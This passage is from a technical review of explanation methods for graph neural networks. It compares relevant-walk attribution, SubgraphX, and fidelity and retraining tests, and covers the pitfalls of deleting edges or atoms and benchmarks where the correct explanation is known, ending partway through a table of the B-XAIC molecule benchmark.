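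It also scores the interactions themselves. The interaction between "not" and "good" is 5 − 1 − (−2) = 6, the part of the score that neither word produces alone. In a molecule that the network correctly identified as containing a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was among all six atoms of the ring. In a mutagenic molecule, the interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did. These examples support explaining by structure better than the readability of a subgraph does, because the scores come from the network's outputs and the method doesn't require the groups to be connected.

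With a nonlinear readout, any two nodes can interact, however far apart. When Muschalik and colleagues trained a network with a two-layer readout on the mutagenicity data, they found interactions beyond the range of message passing. They warn that SubgraphX and related methods assume such interactions are negligible. On BBBP, the assumption seems to have done little harm, since fidelity was about the same with and without it.

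### Relevance for whole walks

A connected subgraph shows which nodes belong together, but not how information moved between them. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduces GNN-LRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that assigns relevance to walks instead.

A graph network uses the adjacency matrix once in every layer. If the network uses ReLUs and has no biases, doubling every entry of the matrix introduces a factor of 2 at each layer, so with T layers the final output grows by a factor of 2ᵀ. The output therefore behaves locally like a polynomial in which every term multiplies exactly T entries of the matrix. Each term corresponds to T edges, which form walks of T steps when put in the order of the layers. A step may stay at the same node, since the matrix includes each node's connection to itself.

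For the four-node chain a–b–c–d from the opening section, with every feature equal to 1, the score of 0.893 at node a splits into five walks:

| Walk | Relevance |
| --- | --- |
| a → a → a | 0.250 |
| b → a → a | 0.204 |
| a → b → a | 0.167 |
| b → b → a | 0.136 |
| c → b → a | 0.136 |

Adding up the walks that start at the same node gives the node scores of 0.417, 0.340 and 0.136. These scores don't show that 0.167 of a's contribution went to b and came back. Four of the five walks use the edge between a and b. They total 0.643, which is how much the score would fall if that edge were removed and the scaling stayed the same. This total includes the walk from a to b and back only once, even though it uses the edge twice, which avoids the double counting in edge gradients.

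The simplest version, GNN-GI, applies gradient times input one layer at a time, starting at the output. It divides the score among the edges of the last layer, then divides each edge's share among the edges that lead to it, and so on down to the input. GNN-LRP replaces each step with a relevance rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Schnake and colleagues prefer GNN-LRP because gradients become noisy in deep networks and biases keep GNN-GI's scores from adding up to the output.

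Each walk needs its own backward pass. An average BBBP molecule has 24 atoms and 26 bonds, so a three-layer network has roughly 760 walks or more, and every further layer multiplies the number by about three. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) searches for the most relevant walks without listing them all. For each node in each layer, the algorithm stores only the best continuation to the output, so the computation needed to find the top walk grows in proportion to the network's depth. Because two negative factors have a positive product, the algorithm searches by absolute value and discards negative walks afterwards. It finds the best routes through single hidden features exactly, but a walk between nodes combines many such routes, so the result for node walks is approximate. An earlier method, *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph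 Attribution via Message Passing* (2022), adds up the relevance of all the walks inside a chosen subgraph, also without listing them.

Schnake and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to film reviews represented as grammar trees. Their two-layer network combined "didn't" and "like" correctly, while a model that only added up single words counted "like" as praise. The network also wrongly classified a sarcastic sentence as positive, because the relevant walks were short phrases such as "more entertained" that left out the wider context. In another sentence, the name "Hugh Grant" counted as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. Averaging over the whole dataset showed a similar bias towards the name "lewis". Such faults would be much harder to notice in a molecule.

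Schnake and colleagues also applied the method to images by treating the feature maps of VGG-16 as a grid of connected nodes. For a photograph that the network classified as "dumbbell", the walks showed that earlier layers detected the dumbbell and the arm separately, and a later block merged them near the wrist. A heatmap would mark both objects without showing that the network combined them.

They tested faithfulness by adding nodes to an empty graph, or removing them from a full one, in the order given by each explanation. A higher average output is better when adding nodes, and a lower average change in the output is better when removing them.

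| Film reviews | Adding words | Removing words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 15.27 | 22.89 |
| Gradient times input, nodes | 19.34 | 21.43 |
| Relevance propagation, nodes | 19.58 | 21.16 |
| GNN-GI | 19.95 | 20.72 |
| GNN-LRP | 20.05 | 20.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 20.23 | 20.37 |

Schnake and colleagues say GNN-LRP is systematically the best method, although GNNExplainer does slightly better in the test that adds words. Scoring walks works better than scoring nodes in both tests, but the differences between methods are small compared with their improvement over random order.

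### The survey's comparison

The survey compared seven methods on six datasets, with each method marking 30% of each graph (a sparsity of 0.7). Besides Grad-CAM, it included another image method, DeepLift, which compares the network's output with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the parts of the input. BA-2Motifs is an artificial dataset in which each random graph has either a house or a five-node ring attached, and the network has to tell which. As in BA-Shapes, all its nodes have the same features.

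In the table, "removed" stands for Fidelity+ (higher is better) and "kept" for Fidelity− (lower is better).

| Method | Graph-SST2, removed | Graph-SST2, kept | BBBP, removed | BBBP, kept | BA-2Motifs, removed | BA-Shapes, removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.092 | 0.275 | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.490 | 0.188 |
| SubgraphX | 0.315 | −0.029 | 0.452 | −0.017 | 0.864 | 0.317 |
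| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | −0.007 | 0.204 | 0.046 | 0.611 | – |
| DeepLift | 0.245 | −0.018 | 0.304 | 0.000 | 0.216 | 0.041 |
| GNN-GI | 0.257 | 0.015 | 0.305 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.172 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.086 | 0.175 | 0.513 | 0.339 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.095 | 0.199 | 0.106 | 0.165 | 0.497 | 0.293 |
| PGExplainer | 0.189 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.202 |

SubgraphX has the highest removal score on all five graph-classification datasets, including two sets of sentence graphs that are not in the table. The survey concludes that explanation methods need to take graph structure into account. It describes DeepLift and Grad-CAM as unstable across datasets and attributes this to their not being designed specifically for graphs. The evidence is good for DeepLift, because it did worse than random marking on both BA-2Motifs and BA-Shapes.

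Grad-CAM, by contrast, beat both GNNExplainer and GNN-LRP on all five graph-classification datasets, both when the marked part was removed and when only that part was kept. It never scored below random marking, whereas GNNExplainer and GNN-LRP did on BBBP, PGExplainer did on BA-2Motifs, and GNN-GI did on both artificial datasets. On Graph-SST2, GNNExplainer's removal score was hardly better than random. So the graph methods weren't consistently better than the image methods. Grad-CAM uses the features of the last layer, which contain structural information from message passing. This may be why it handled BA-2Motifs when DeepLift didn't. Grad-CAM couldn't be tested on BA-Shapes, a node-classification task on which GNNExplainer did well.

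There are also reasons to be cautious about SubgraphX's lead. Three of the survey's four authors had developed it. It looks for subgraphs whose presence raises the class probability, which is close to what the test measures, and removal scores have problems of their own. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the random baseline scores edges while SubgraphX and Grad-CAM choose nodes. In a sentence graph, removing a word removes its meaning, but cutting an edge leaves the word in place. SubgraphX differs from the other methods in its search and scoring as well as in requiring connected subgraphs, so its lead doesn't show that this requirement is what helps.

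Schnake and colleagues found GNN-LRP slightly better than GNN-GI, but in the survey GNN-GI's removal score on film reviews is almost twice as high as GNN-LRP's. The two comparisons used different networks, word features and tests, and any of these might explain the disagreement. A ranking of methods on one film-review network may not hold for another.

### Exact attribution by design

Some recent work on the same datasets returns to scoring nodes. In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from integrated gradients, which normally approximates its integral with a finite sum. They change the network so that a short sum gives the integral exactly.

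Their network, PolyGIN, replaces the ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned number for each hidden feature, and uses only linear operations elsewhere. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after L blocks the class score has degree at most 2ᴸ in the node features, and its gradient has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical method, integrates any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly with m well-chosen points, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ points are enough for the gradient.

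With one block, one point in the middle of the path is enough. For example, if f(x) = x + x², the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, then the gradient, 1 + 2x, is 3 at the midpoint. Multiplying that by the change in input, 2, gives 6, which equals f(2) − f(0). The four-block network in the experiments needs eight points, and with eight the attributions added up to the change in the score to within rounding error.

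The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. PolyGIN classified 90.2% of Graph-SST2 correctly, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary network of the same design, and the two were almost equal on BBBP. Feng and colleagues report better fidelity than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Grad-CAM and ordinary integrated gradients, both for removing the marked nodes and for keeping only them. They didn't compare their method with SubgraphX, whose subgraphs may still do better than node scores. They credit the result to the whole framework, so it is unclear how much of it comes from exact integration.

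Only the integral is exact. The scores still depend on the baseline, which is zero for every feature, and they divide credit among node features but give none to edges. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with ReLUs or attention, so it doesn't help with a network that someone has already trained.

### Explaining a language model through a graph

If people can read explanations of sentence graphs, a graph network might also help to explain a language model. Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues (2025) tried this with BERT in *From Text to Graph*. They turned each sentence into a tree with nodes for words and for phrases such as "noun phrase", trained a graph network to reproduce BERT's answers, and explained that network with SubgraphX. The graph network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to BERT's on news topics (0.93 compared with 0.94) but further below it on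 film reviews (0.85 compared with 0.92).

SubgraphX then explains the graph network, but BERT may have reached the same answer in another way. The node features also come from a version of BERT already trained on the task, a choice the survey avoided when it built Graph-SST2. A word's features may therefore contain BERT's prediction for the whole sentence, so a two-node subgraph could preserve the graph network's prediction even if BERT relied on words outside that subgraph.

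## What goes wrong when edges or atoms are removed

SubgraphX selects a subgraph by removing nodes and rerunning the network, and the fidelity scores used to evaluate that subgraph are computed in much the same way. Occlusion is therefore both a way to explain a graph network and the usual way to test explanations, and both uses depend on the network's output for a damaged graph.

Molecules are an extreme case. Ethanol, drawn without its hydrogens, is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. Deleting the bond between carbon and oxygen leaves that carbon with three bonds, one to the other carbon and two to hydrogens, but carbon in a stable molecule forms four. If the atom's features include its valence, as they did in Pope and colleagues' networks, the features now contradict the graph. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out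 that such fragments break the valency rules and so never appear in the training data. Keeping only the explanation changes the graph even more. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an NO₂ group. This explanation has just two bonds and is unlike anything in a training set of whole molecules.

### Deletion, zero features and zero weights

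Removing part of a graph can mean deleting a node or an edge, setting a node's features to zero, or setting an edge's weight to zero. The choice matters, as the four-node chain a–b–c–d from the opening section shows, again with every feature equal to 1. The last column is the average over the nodes, which a readout might use to classify the whole graph.

| Change | Score at a | Average over nodes |
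| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.893 | 0.990 |
| Set c's feature to zero | 0.757 | 0.718 |
| Give the edge b–c a weight of zero | 0.757 | 0.687 |
| Delete the edge b–c | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Delete c and its edges | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Setting c's feature to zero leaves c in the graph as an empty neighbour, which in a molecule would be an atom of no element. Setting the weight of the edge b–c to zero stops any signal from crossing it, but the scaling at b still counts c as a neighbour. Deleting the edge changes the scaling as well. The share of its own value that b keeps rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the weight of the edge a–b rises from 0.408 to 0.5. Together, these increases more than make up for the lost signal from c. Deleting c has the same effect on b and also leaves d without neighbours.

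The table applies when setting an edge's weight to zero does not change the scaling. If the software recalculates the neighbour counts from the edge weights, a zero weight has the same effect as deleting the edge. The two also have the same effect in networks that multiply each message by its edge weight and add the messages without scaling.

In some networks, setting an edge's weight to zero doesn't stop the message. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) used a layer that adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's features and then applies a ReLU, so the features still get through when the weight is zero. The paper compared zero weights with deletion on MUTAG by removing 90% of the edges each way, starting with those in the NH₂ and NO₂ groups, and training the network further on the altered graphs. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with zero weights and by 18 or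 28 points with deletion (the paper gives both figures). Zero weights therefore seem a poor way to test whether such a network depends on an edge.

### A house that the network did not recognise

Wu and colleagues give an example of how misleading removal can be. Their dataset TR3 has 3,000 graphs, each a random tree with a house, cycle or crane motif attached, and the network has to name the motif. The network correctly classified one graph as "house". Given only the house, it assigned that class a probability of 0.21, below the one-in-three chance of a random guess. It assigned 0.70 when given another subgraph that contained less of the relevant information.

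Over the whole dataset, the importance score, which is based on the network's output for the correct class, averaged 0.958 for full graphs and 0.438 for the motifs alone. For handwritten digits converted to graphs, it fell from 0.982 to 0.408.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low score to the unfamiliar input, but the network may also have relied on more than the house motif. Cutting the house from its tree removes a neighbour from the node that joined them, so a network that counts neighbours no longer receives the pattern it learned. In that case the house alone isn't a complete explanation, and a low score is partly justified.

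### Completing the subgraph before scoring it

To correct for the unfamiliar input, Wu and colleagues treat it as a confounder, something that affects both which subgraph one tests and what the network predicts. They can't measure it, so they use the front-door adjustment, a technique from causal inference that estimates an effect through an intermediate variable. Here the intermediate variable is a completed graph g*, which contains the explanation m and should resemble the training data:

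P(Y | do(m)) = Σ P(g* | m) · Σ P(Y | g*, m′) · P(m′)

The outer sum runs over completed graphs and the inner sum over possible subgraphs m′. do(m) means setting the subgraph to m instead of observing it. The network's output depends only on the graph it receives, so the inner sum is its output for g*. In practice, the method generates several completed graphs, runs the unchanged network on each, and averages the probabilities.

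A second network generates the completed graphs by predicting which pairs of nodes an edge should join. During its training, a third network classifies graphs as generated or real. For one negative film review, the explanation included "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". This explanation scored 0.385 by itself and 0.913 when averaged over 50 completed graphs.

Wu and colleagues then ranked six explainers, including Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer, with and without the correction. For TR3 and the digits, the reference ranking ordered the explainers by how precisely they marked the motif or digit. With the correction, the rank correlation with this reference rose from 0.011 to 0.943 on TR3 and from −0.142 to 0.943 on the digits. For film reviews, the reference came from 70 volunteers who chose the best explanations, and the correlation rose only from 0.657 to 0.714.

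The correction worked less well for single explanations. In the case that Wu and colleagues call the most notable improvement, the correlation between an explanation's score and its precision rose from −0.11 to 0.17. The generator can add edges only between nodes that are already in the explanation, so it can't restore the tree around a house motif. Completed motifs on TR3 still scored only 0.603 on average. The generator also receives the full graph and learns patterns typical of each class, so it might put back evidence that the explanation left out, as inpainting models sometimes do with photographs.

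### Fine-tuning the network at each step

Amara and colleagues leave the damaged graphs as they are and adapt the network to them, as remove-and-retrain does for images. Their test, GInX-Eval, works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the edges of every graph with an explainer.
2. Delete the top 10% of edges from the training and test graphs.
3. Train the existing network further on the reduced training graphs.
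4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is one minus this accuracy, so a higher score means that the deleted edges carried more information.
5. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on.

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first. It multiplies each increase in the GInX score by 1 − t, where t is the share of edges already deleted, and adds up the results. A 0.4 drop in accuracy contributes 0.4 if it happens in the first step, but only 0.2 if it happens after half the edges are gone.

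To check the test, they compared three reference rankings. "Truth" ranks the known motif first, "Inverse" ranks it last, and "Random" ignores it. On artificial graphs with attached house or grid motifs, accuracy fell sharply with Truth after 10% of the edges were removed, began to fall with Random after 20%, and didn't fall with Inverse. Without the extra training, accuracy fell with all three, even though only uninformative edges had been removed with Inverse. This is good evidence that unfamiliar input can lower accuracy by itself.

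Ordinary fidelity scores did badly on the same rankings. When Amara and colleagues kept only the marked edges, Inverse scored best on graphs made from handwritten digits, and Random scored best on BA-2Motifs.

They then tested well-known explainers on six datasets. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, edge occlusion and PGExplainer did no better than random marking. GNNExplainer did better than the gradient methods, which contradicts the survey by Yuan and colleagues. (The paper is inconsistent about PGExplainer, which it later describes as performing well on the GInX score.)

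However, on every dataset with known motifs except Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings, Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth did. Amara and colleagues point out that losing a few edges of a motif can destroy it. Deleting 30% of edges at random removes at least one of a house's six edges about 88% of the time. Scattered deletion is therefore more damaging on graphs than on images, where a network can fill in missing pixels from their neighbours. Where the correct explanation hardly beats random marking, an explainer that doesn't beat random marking may still be fairly good.

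As with remove-and-retrain, the extra training also means the test no longer evaluates the original network. On MUTAG, accuracy was still 85% after random changes to half the edges, compared with 91% for intact molecules.

### Two retraining tests that disagree

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, retrained networks from scratch on only the edges an explainer ranked most important, and separately on only those it ranked least important. If the explainer is good, accuracy should be high in the first case and low in the second. They tested Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX on five datasets.

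In most of Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, GNNExplainer performed about as well as random marking, although Amara and colleagues had recommended it. Grad-CAM's results were relatively stable, while PGExplainer's varied the most. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer found both the house and the five-node ring for one type of network, but missed one of the two shapes for another type. When Rezaei and colleagues added a third class with triangles, PGExplainer did no better than random marking.

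Some of the disagreement may come from how the two papers treat the test graphs. Amara and colleagues delete edges from the test graphs too, while Rezaei and colleagues keep them intact because deletion can create patterns that reveal the class. But the papers also use different networks and mostly different datasets, so the cause is hard to identify.

Training on reduced graphs and testing on intact ones also creates a mismatch. Rezaei and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only when the network still classifies intact graphs well, since the edges it trained on must then have been informative. Poor classification is ambiguous because the training may have failed for other reasons. This rule is sensible, but it leaves many low scores hard to interpret.

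Their results also show that deleting bonds can leave much of the information in place, because an atom without bonds still has features and the readout still includes them. With almost all bonds deleted, networks reached 65% accuracy on MUTAG and 85% on ENZYME, a set of proteins in six classes. When Rezaei and colleagues also deleted the isolated nodes, accuracy fell to 17% and 65%, respectively. The paper may have swapped the two datasets, because 17% is what guessing gives with six classes and is far below chance with two. Either way, the high accuracy came largely from the atoms, not the bonds the explainer had chosen.

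In another experiment, they trained a GIN and a GCN on the edges that Grad-CAM had marked for a GIN. The GCN learned much more from these edges than the GIN did. The result of a retraining test therefore depends on which network is retrained, even when the explanations are identical.

### Removing a random part of the explanation

Zheng and colleagues keep the network unchanged and make the damage smaller. Let E(S, α) be a random selection from a set of edges S that includes each edge with probability α. As before, p is the probability of the predicted class, G the full graph and m the explanation. Their robust versions of fidelity are

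- Fidelity+: the average of p(G) − p(G without E(m, α₁))
- Fidelity−: the average of p(G) − p(m together with E(G without m, α₂))

These are the ordinary scores when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. When α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, no edges are deleted, so both scores are zero. Zheng and colleagues use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, so they delete about a tenth of the edges inside the explanation for one score and about a tenth of those outside it for the other. They average over 50 random selections.

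To test the scores, the researchers degraded the correct motifs by known amounts, deleting some edges and adding others. Fidelity+ should be lower for explanations further from the motif, so its ideal rank correlation with this distance is −1.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
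| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The robust score ranks explanations almost perfectly except for GIN on Tree-Grid, where its order is exactly wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the network may not use the grids as intended, and the score's ranking may be right even though it differs from the supposedly correct one. The correlations also use averages over many explanations of similar quality, so they don't show that the score can reliably rank two individual explanations.

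Random deletion may also help by giving partial credit, apart from making the input more familiar. Suppose a network outputs 1 if all six edges of a house are present and 0 otherwise. One explanation marks all six edges, and another marks three of them plus three irrelevant ones. Ordinary Fidelity+ is 1 for both, because deleting either explanation destroys the house. If each marked edge is instead deleted with probability α₁ = 0.1, the scores are 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47 and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, even though unfamiliar input plays no role in this example.

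The robust score does worse with redundant evidence. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction and the explanation marks both, ordinary Fidelity+ is again 1. The robust score is only 0.01, because the prediction changes only when the same random selection removes both edges. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, like the ordinary ones, favour explanations that are too large.

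### Later criticism of fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (2024) continues this line of work. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) groups it with robust fidelity as methods that randomise or fine-tune the evaluation, and notes that all such corrections leave the explanation itself unchanged. It also describes two papers by Azzolin and colleagues. The first, from 2025, showed that different measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable. The second, from 2026, constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model. This problem is more serious because better removal may not solve it.

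Some researchers now give fidelity a smaller role. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports it only for completeness and relies mainly on agreement with human annotations. Comparing explanations with annotations avoids damaged graphs, but it measures only how plausible an explanation looks to people unless the network uses what the annotators marked.

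### Gradient attribution on eight models

A large evaluation from 2026 still uses ordinary removal. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve methods for learning from graphs under conditions such as missing edges and rare classes. For eight of the methods, they also tested whether gradients identify the edges behind a node's classification. They scored each edge by adding the lengths of the gradients with respect to the features of its two end nodes:

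score(u, v) = ‖∂S/∂x_u‖ + ‖∂S/∂x_v‖

They then masked the top 10% of edges within two steps of the node, and separately masked all the others. The characterization score combines the two results:

2 · Fid₊ · (1 − Fid₋) / (Fid₊ + 1 − Fid₋)

The final figure is 100 times the difference between the score for the gradient's edges and the score for the same number of random edges. Averaged over eight datasets, it was 31.30 for GFT, 27.23 for GraphSAGE and 24.26 for GIT. The other five models scored 14.00 or less. GraphSAGE is an ordinary supervised network, while GFT and GIT are foundation models, which learn from many graphs before adapting to a task.

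The comparison with random edges controls for the number of missing edges but not for their position. Suppose a node has four neighbours, each with nine further neighbours, which makes 40 edges. The node's own features usually have a large gradient, so the four edges that touch it tend to rank highest and form the top 10%. Masking them cuts the node off from the rest of the graph. Four random edges would include only 0.4 of these on average. Gradients could therefore outperform random selection without showing which neighbours mattered. Random edges at the same distance from the node would be a fairer comparison.

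Differences between models are even harder to interpret. If a model relies mostly on the node's own features, masking edges changes little. With a Fid₊ of 0.05, the characterization score can't exceed 0.095 even if Fid₋ is zero, so such a model can't reach a lift of 31 however accurate its attributions are. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) makes the related argument that scores based on a model's raw outputs are unreliable across models with different output scales and decision boundaries.

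Models may also react differently to the loss of neighbours. GraphSAGE usually processes a node's own features separately from the average of its neighbours, so the neighbour part becomes zero when all edges are removed. In Kipf and Welling's network, the node's own features get more weight if the scaling changes. This difference could make GraphSAGE's predictions more sensitive to masking, though Guo and colleagues didn't test that.

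Training on graphs with missing edges doesn't explain the ranking by itself. GFT, GIT and BGRL were all trained on graphs with 20% of the edges randomly dropped, yet BGRL is among the lower five. GraphSAGE had no such training and came second. Repeating the test with robust fidelity would show more directly how much of each model's lift depends on severe damage to the graph.

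## Graph benchmarks where the right explanation is known

Robust fidelity and retraining try to correct a test that damages the graph, but another kind of test leaves the graph intact. Researchers choose a rule, label graphs by it, train a network on the labels, and check whether the explanation marks the parts that the rule depends on. Molecules suit this approach because software can find every molecule that contains a certain chemical group and list the group's atoms.

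### Image methods on molecules with known rules

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues compared image methods in this way. One task was to detect benzene rings. Others were to detect a combination, such as fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen). For these combinations, the data contained equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second and neither, so a network couldn't succeed by detecting one group alone. They also used a regression task and three of the artificial datasets from the GNNExplainer paper, including BA-Shapes.

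They trained four types of network. The graph convolutional network (GCN) sends only node features as messages, and the MPNN also uses edge features. Graph Nets add features for the whole graph, and the graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each neighbour gets. For each combination of network type, task and method, they evaluated explanations on the best-predicting 10% of 195 configurations, all with a predictive performance above 95%.

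The methods were gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, CAM and, for the GAT, attention weights. The baseline for integrated gradients was a graph with the same edges but "unspecified" atoms and bonds. A network trained only on real molecules would not necessarily give a neutral prediction for such a graph, so Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added blank graphs with random labels to the training data.

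They judged the methods on four criteria:

- Accuracy is the AUC for ranking the correct atoms above the others.
- Consistency is how little the accuracy varies between good networks.
- Faithfulness is whether the explanations get worse when the network does.
- Stability is how little the accuracy changes after small edits to a molecule that affect neither its label nor the prediction.

The measure of faithfulness is Kendall's tau between the networks' predictive accuracy and the accuracy of their explanations, calculated across networks trained on data damaged by different amounts. With four networks there are six pairs. If the better network also has the better explanations in five of them, the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

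They damaged the data in two ways. They shuffled some of the labels, and, separately, they trained networks to detect a group P while increasing the share of molecules with P that also contained a group Q. As this share rose, the networks increasingly learned to detect both groups, so a faithful explanation should increasingly mark both.

The table shows which methods performed best and the share of pairwise comparisons in which the difference was statistically significant. The figures for consistency and faithfulness leave out Graph Nets, whose results varied a lot.

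| Criterion | Best methods | Significant comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | CAM, integrated gradients | 90% |
| Consistency | CAM, integrated gradients | 37.5% |
| Faithfulness, shuffled labels | CAM | 94% |
| Faithfulness, misleading correlation | CAM, integrated gradients | 48.8% |
| Stability | CAM | 71.7% |

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM with a GCN. If the architecture rules out CAM, they recommend integrated gradients first and Grad-CAM second. Grad-CAM did best on graphs without node features. Attention weights performed poorly.

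The tasks may favour CAM somewhat. CAM can credit an atom for evidence from its neighbour, but a benzene ring is compact, so the misplaced credit often stays inside the ring.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020) objected that the comparison left out GNNExplainer, and another that most of the methods had not been designed for graphs. The published version includes attention but still leaves out GNNExplainer. It therefore shows which image methods work best on graphs, but not whether they work better than graph methods. The reviewers also criticised the reliance on molecular data and the use of fixed settings for each attribution method. For example, the paper used the SmoothGrad noise level that gave the best explanations on the benzene task.

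Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also noticed that the explanations became less accurate late in training, even when the networks' predictions did not. Comparing the explanations with the rule can't show whether the methods became worse at explaining the networks or the networks stopped using the whole group.

### Networks that ignore the planted motif

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made this problem the subject of *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The correct labels follow from the planted motif, but a network can often predict them without using the motif, or by using only part of it. A faithful explanation then gets a low score. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises their examples:

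- A network may predict class A by default and look only for evidence of class B. The motif for class A then plays no part in any prediction.
- Part of a motif may be enough to identify it.
- A trivial method, such as marking the nearest neighbours, may match the motif without consulting the network.
- The network may be badly trained, or its architecture may force it to process other parts of the graph too.

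*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that, for several types of node in the house test, partial evidence (the square or the triangle alone) led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house.

Suppose a network recognises houses only by the triangle, and an explanation gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and all other edges 0. Three of the house's six edges then rank above every edge outside the house, and the other three tie with the outside edges. The AUC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An explanation that marks the whole house gets an AUC of 1, although it is less faithful to the network. Differences between methods on BA-Shapes are often smaller than this gap of 0.25.

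Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement datasets, called infection, community and saturation. In the infection data, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and a node's class is its distance from the nearest infected node. If only one shortest path connects the two, the network needs every edge on it, because a missing edge would stop the signal along that path.

According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), the comparison included saliency, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fits a simpler probabilistic model to the network's responses. Chaszczewicz reports that the two graph methods did badly and the gradient methods had mixed results. No method did well on all three datasets.

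### Ten explainers and eight architectures

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, followed this advice on a larger scale. They tested seven methods from image research, counting node and edge versions separately, as well as GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer. They used eight architectures, including GCN, GAT and GIN, and left out most networks that had not learned the task well. They measured plausibility and fidelity. Plausibility is the AUC for finding the planted motif. Fidelity combines versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for graph classification and uses only Fidelity− for node classification.

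The first four datasets in the table are for graph classification and the last two for node classification. The table shows which method achieved the highest score on any architecture.

| Dataset | Task | Most plausible | Highest fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | Detect a 3 by 3 grid | Integrated gradients, edges | PGExplainer |
| Grid-House | Detect a grid and a house together | PGExplainer | Integrated gradients, edges |
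| Stars | Count star-shaped motifs | Integrated gradients, edges | Gradient, edges |
| House-Color | Find the colour of a uniform house | Guided backpropagation | PGExplainer |
| Shapes | BA-Shapes | Grad-CAM | PGExplainer |
| Infection | Distance from an infected node | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |

Image methods take 8 of the 12 places, about what one would expect if neither group were better, since they made up 7 of the 10 methods. For graph classification, methods that score edges did better on average than those that score nodes. The plain edge gradient was the best overall for plausibility, and integrated gradients on edges was the best for fidelity. GNNExplainer never came first in the table, but it had the best average across architectures for node classification.

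Grad-CAM's success at node classification calls for some caution, because only a node's own final features determine its predicted class. Longa and colleagues average the gradients over all nodes, then multiply each node's features by this average. A node can therefore score highly because it has the right features, even if it didn't influence the prediction. Grad-CAM has the same problem with image networks when it highlights an animal that can't affect the network's output.

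The results also depended on the network's architecture. In graph classification, GCN was the easiest to explain overall and GIN the hardest, though their layers are about equally simple. Longa and colleagues couldn't account for the difference.

They did find evidence of default classes. In Grid-House, a graph belongs to class 1 if it has both motifs and to class 0 if it has only one. For class 1, plausible explanations also had high fidelity. For class 0, the most plausible explanations had low fidelity and the least plausible had high fidelity, which is expected if the networks predict class 0 whenever they don't detect both motifs.

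In Stars, Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks four graphs that contained only one, two, three or four separate stars. Every network put all four graphs in the class for three or four stars. They conclude that the stars alone don't determine the prediction. This seems right for the networks' behaviour, but the graphs also lack the usual random background, which makes them unlike the training data.

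### Fifty thousand molecules and seven rules

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) introduces a larger benchmark of molecules. It labels 50,000 drug-like molecules from the ChEMBL database by seven rules. The table shows the average share of a molecule that the correct explanation covers, and how well two types of network learned each rule. Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, and 100% is perfect.

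| Rule | Atoms in the explanation | GCN, macro-F1 | GIN, macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains boron | 4.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
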